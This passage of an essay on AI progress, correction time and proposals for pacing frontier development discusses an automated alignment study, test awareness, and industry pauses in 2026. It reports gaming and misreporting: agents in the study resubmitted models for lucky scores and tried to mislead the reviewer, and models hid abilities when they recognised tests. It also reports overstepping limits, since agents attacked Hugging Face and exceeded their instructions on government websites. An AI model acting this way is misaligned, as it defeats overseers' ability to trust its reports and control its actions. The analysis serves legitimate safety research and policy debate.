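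Speeding up only part of the process would not fully offset faster progress. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in and another 30 to warn the Australian agency. Suppose AI made detection ten times faster, but managers still took 30 days to establish the facts and decide what to do. The delay would fall from 84 days to about 35. At ten times today's pace of progress, capability would grow about 7.5 times during those 35 days, compared with 118 times over the full 84 days. At today's pace, it would grow only 1.6 times over 84 days.

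### Correction time compared with doubling time

In the formula, how much AI improves before a mistake is corrected depends only on the ratio of correction time to doubling time. The speed of improvement alone is therefore not enough to predict how difficult a mistake will be to correct.

Suppose one laboratory's AI systems double in capability every 12 days, but its staff can find a fault, shut the system down and restore a sound version within a day. Capability grows by about 6% before the repair. A second laboratory's systems double every four months, but reversing a mistake takes two years because its customers depend on them heavily. Capability grows 64-fold in that time. If the mistake affects later systems in both cases, the second laboratory has the bigger problem, even though its systems improve more slowly.

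The formula leaves out the harm done before the repair. If an AI system helped someone release a dangerous virus, switching the system off the next day wouldn't undo the release. A fast mistake can be safer than a slow one only if people can reverse, or at least bear, its effects.

If people can never undo a mistake, its correction time is infinite, and so is the ratio, whatever the doubling time. A gradual change people can't reverse can therefore be worse than a sudden fault they can repair the same day. Wiener also saw a danger in slow processes. He wrote that 50 years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, so one scientist can see only a small part of what the work will lead to. People may notice a slow mistake late because each of them sees so little of it.

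When a mistake is reversible, halving the correction time reduces growth during the delay by the same amount as doubling the doubling time. At ten times today's pace, either change would cut growth during the 84-day delay from 118-fold to about 11-fold.

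## Whether correction can keep pace or progress be slowed

If AI progress speeds up, people can try to correct mistakes faster or slow the progress down. Either would limit how far AI advances before a correction takes effect. Some evidence about both comes from 2026, when researchers had AI agents repair faults in other AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training for a time.

### AI agents that repair models

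In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could train bad behaviour out of a model with little human help. Two of the three did the work at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8.

Of the ten failures they chose, four are familiar harms of present-day systems: social bias, privacy violations, flattery and made-up claims. Three worry people who fear stronger AI: deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The other three are hiding uncertainty, complying with disguised harmful requests, and obeying instructions planted in a document.

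Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and code before trying again, and they repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed. If a model avoided a fault in 60% of test cases before training and in 90% afterwards, the method closed (90 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 75%, of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and a method that brought no improvement on one of them scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on a single test. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

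The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals closed 20%.

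This comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. It is better evidence that agents can search through many ideas cheaply. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

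The team also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to repair an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released version. This is an encouraging sign that today's AI can help make its successors safe. But Sonnet 5 scores only two points lower than Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger system.

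A version of the study on Anthropic's blog has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's wording, "well-characterized", is more accurate because the agents could work only on faults that people already knew how to measure.

### What AI can and can't speed up

AI speeds up correction most when a computer can run a test and score it quickly. It can search software for bugs, read records of an attack, try hundreds of repairs and check whether each one breaks something else. Hugging Face used AI this way to investigate the July attack.

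Even some computer tests are slow. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers might need many long runs to see whether a repair worked. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Lermen expects the same imbalance, because a model that notices it is being tested can behave well for that reason alone, but it can't fake a correct solution to a mathematics problem.

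Automation could therefore speed up correction and still leave people worse off. Suppose it cuts correction time from 84 days to 42 but also cuts the doubling time of AI capability from four months to one. Capability would grow 2.6-fold before the correction was complete, compared with 1.6-fold without automation.

Outside the laboratory, AI can do much of the preparation, but that doesn't always make the work finish sooner. If an AI system's medical advice causes harm only after six months of treatment, doctors need about six months to confirm that a corrected version is safe. A court has to hear both sides and allow appeals, however quickly AI sorts the documents. Legislators often disagree about what they want, and better information doesn't settle that. The public also has to trust a decision, which may be hard if it relied on advice from the kind of system in dispute.

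Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar complaint about politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

### Which decisions can wait for AI

Some decisions might be easier once AI is good enough to help with them. A sceptic could say this applies to everything except alignment. On this view, a superintelligence with the wrong aims would take over and no other preparation would matter, but people could ask one with the right aims to solve their other problems.

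William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reject this view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Some challenges, which could include new weapons of mass destruction, arise before a trustworthy superintelligence exists to help. Other problems arise later, but the chance to prevent them comes sooner. Countries might find it easier to agree on who may claim resources in space, for example, before any of them can reach those resources. What people do now can also affect when they get good advice from AI and whether they use it.

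By this reasoning, a decision can wait if the problem arises late, the options stay open and people will still be free to act on the advice. The decision about how to spend the wealth from a fully automated economy may meet those conditions, but the decision about whether one company may have sole control of the first superintelligence does not, because the company would already have it by the time anyone could ask the system.

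MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that getting the most important challenges right would leave people better able to correct later mistakes. This is a reason to protect that ability first, even if people leave many other questions for later.

### Whether a flawed AI can find flaws

An AI system that checks other systems may itself be faulty. Chen and colleagues discuss a warning from Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people find hard to supervise. If an agent wrongly reports that a new model has no hidden aims, and people can't detect the error, they may release the model with more confidence than they would have had without the report.

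Lermen adds that alignment research is still trying to produce a reliable AI overseer, so researchers can't assume they will have one. Tests also become less informative when a model can detect them. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in the internal activity of its Mythos model in 29% of transcripts, though the model's output mentioned this in only about 1%.

Chen and colleagues reply that their experiment used tests chosen in advance, so nobody had to rely on an agent's claim that a repair had worked. The agents never saw the test questions, and another AI system read their code before it ran. A later search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods the team reports as successful came from cheating.

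This is a good reply for known faults, but the checks weren't fully independent. The reviewer and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they could miss the same faults, and AI models graded some of the tests. Chen and colleagues also say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might manipulate the scoring.

The reply also doesn't cover failures that nobody has a test for. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, and hundreds of automated researchers would not have helped unless somebody had thought to measure it. People would still have to decide what to look for, and a new system's most dangerous failures may be ones nobody has seen before.

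### From a letter to a plan

Doubts about automated correction are one reason to consider slowing AI progress. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

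The letter asks for the ability to slow down, so a person could sign it without wanting to slow down yet. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that the letter gives little justification for its claims and that its request could cover many different policies.

In September, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. He had become convinced because AI had begun to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan, in which companies would admit independent evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments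 would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

The proposals since then work in different ways, and some would fail without the others.

### Speed limits and waiting periods

One option in the 22-author paper is a speed limit, which would cap how much AI capability may grow in a given period. With a cap of 19% a month, capability would take at least four months to double, which is about today's pace. Companies could automate as much research as they liked, but they couldn't turn all of it into more capable models at once.

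The cap needs a measure that companies can't easily manipulate and that tracks what people fear. The same progress looks very different when measured by time horizons than by the Epoch index. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently.

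A waiting period instead limits how often one model can help build the next. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that, for roughly the first 60 to 90 days, the law bar companies from using a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones. The responsible agency could extend the wait, and safety work would have narrow exemptions. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using such a model for capabilities research.

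A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year. Like any minimum generation time, it would rule out a literal singularity but not extremely fast growth, because it doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last. If each of four generations were 1.7 times as capable as the last, capability would grow about eightfold in a year, as it does now when measured by time horizons. If each were ten times as capable, capability would grow 10,000-fold.

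A waiting period therefore works best with a limit on the size of each step. Companies could also keep using their older models for research during the wait. They might release a series of models that each fell just short of "significantly more powerful", so the agency would have to count the models' combined progress.

### Pauses at set thresholds

Some proposals impose no limit until AI reaches a dangerous level. IFP would first have experts identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move computing power and staff to other work, such as bringing existing AI to more users, developing new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand failures.

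This would allow AI to improve much faster than it does today. IFP aims to avoid something like a daily repeat of Claude Mythos, which greatly increased leading models' ability to attack computer systems. People who doubt an intelligence explosion could also accept the plan, since a threshold that nobody reaches imposes very little burden.

Amodei favours a stricter version, in which the law would forbid companies to train or use models above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, and an agency would set the levels. OpenAI has suggested a similar system, in which a company would have to show that it had controlled the risks of one level before moving to the next. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

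All these plans depend on noticing the threshold in time. If a model recognises a test and hides its abilities, or if one large step takes AI well past the threshold, the pause may begin too late. IFP sensibly leaves the exact thresholds to later analysis, so nobody can yet judge how much protection they would give.

### Auditors inside the companies

Embedded auditors would work inside an AI company with access like its employees have. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. An ordinary auditor might test a finished model, while an embedded one could watch the training, read internal warnings and check whether staff follow the safety rules. An embedded auditor might have questioned OpenAI's decision to continue its cybersecurity evaluation after the alert of 27 June.

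Auditors could shorten the time it takes to notice a mistake. They don't slow progress by themselves, but they could verify that a company was keeping to a limit on progress, so its competitors would have less reason to suspect cheating.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and has begun working with them. OpenAI promised to do the same. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises both commitments but writes that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will achieve much unless a bad result has consequences. An evaluator who finds a serious problem must be able to report it to someone who can make the company stop.

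### Stopping particular work in data centres

A government that could only cut the power to a data centre would also interrupt the hospitals, shops and scientists that used it. The 22-author paper therefore calls for a way to pause particular work, such as the training of a dangerous model, while everything else continues. To do that, the government would need to know what the computers were doing.

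IFP proposes that the US government and industry work together to develop this technology, test it on real hardware, and build one data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor computing in other countries without those countries' help.

Verification matters most between rivals. The United States and China each have a reason not to stop if the other might secretly continue, and neither will just trust the other's promise to stop. A reliable check could make an agreement possible, but IFP is asking for prototypes and testing sites, so this part of the plan is probably the furthest from ready.

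### The pauses of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work, Heath reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

The company paused again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume only with additional safeguards and expected to have to "hit pause" again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from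 the internet, and that OpenAI has since built a system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds.

Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. The company had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could work on alignment and guard the model better against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who considers this substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

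These cases show that individual companies can choose to hold back important training for weeks, but not that the whole industry can. OpenAI and Anthropic acted separately, each decided for itself when it had done enough, and their rivals were free to continue.

Anthropic's smaller research projects continued too, and it released new versions of two models in November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original schedule. But the post also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors could have had legal consequences. So it is reasonable to believe the delay is real, though harder to tell how much it costs the company.

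At today's pace, AI capability grows by about 27% in six weeks. At ten times that pace, it would grow about 11-fold in the same period. A six-week pause would then give people far more protection, but a company that paused alone would also fall much further behind. The voluntary restraint of 2026 is weak evidence that companies would act the same way during an intelligence explosion.

### Rivals, governments and the cost of delay

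In early December 2026, industry-wide waiting periods and capability limits were still only proposals. Amodei wants Congress to act because he doesn't think every company will comply voluntarily. Some forms of cooperation between companies are also legally difficult without government support.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was already ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Limits that keep every company in its current position benefit the leader, so an independent agency would judge them better than the leading company would. That conflict of interest doesn't make the limits useless, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call even though his company stood to lose ground.

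Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, also endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might prevent misuse by customers, but companies could still use them internally to speed up their research.

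The US government has refused to slow AI. President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and wanted to stay there. That same week, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, so the two governments can cooperate on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) compares American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Clark co-founded Anthropic and signed the 22-author paper, so he represents one side of the argument.

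Chinese reactions were also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei and IFP both want tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A larger American lead would give American companies more room to slow down, but trying to secure that lead could make China less willing to agree to limits.

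In the strategy paper that Clark discusses, the research organisation RAND treats whether mutual restraint is possible as one of the main uncertainties. If countries can cooperate, they could agree to a verified global halt above certain capability levels. If they can't, a country that wanted a halt would have to force it on others, which could start a war. RAND recommends paying now to keep several options open.

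Slowing down also has a drawback even if everyone agrees to it. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a delay of a year or two could mean that many people die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could delay cures and partly because he thinks an authoritarian state might continue alone.

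What people lose from slower progress depends on what slows down. A pause in training doesn't take existing models away from doctors or scientists. IFP suggests that its plan could bring some benefits sooner by moving computing power from automated AI research to practical uses. That might speed up cures that today's models can help find, but it wouldn't produce discoveries that need a more capable model.

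### Measures that serve both fears

Some of these measures would help with both an intelligence explosion and the harms of present-day systems.

| Measure | Use against an intelligence explosion | Use against present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Gives warning from weaker systems | Lets people fix a fault before it harms others |
| Independent audits | Can find dangerous behaviour during training | Can find bias and poor security |
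| Power to withdraw a system | Can stop a faulty model from helping to build successors | Ends the use of a harmful system |
| Speed limits and waiting periods | Give people more time to study each generation | Little, because the harmful systems are already in use |
| Means to stop training in data centres | Can halt a dangerous run | Little |
| Appeals and compensation | Little | Help people whom a system has wronged |

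Whether a shared measure helps both groups depends on its details. A law that required reports only of attempted escapes and cyberattacks would have missed the Dutch benefits scandal. An audit that covered only products on sale would miss a model that a company used internally to design its successor. The power to withdraw a system is useful only while people can still manage without it and shut down every copy.

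Alignment research can also address both fears, as the ten failures in the Anthropic experiment show. A method that reduces bias or invented claims could help people who use AI now. The same agents might later help researchers find deception in a stronger model, if somebody has worked out how to test for it.
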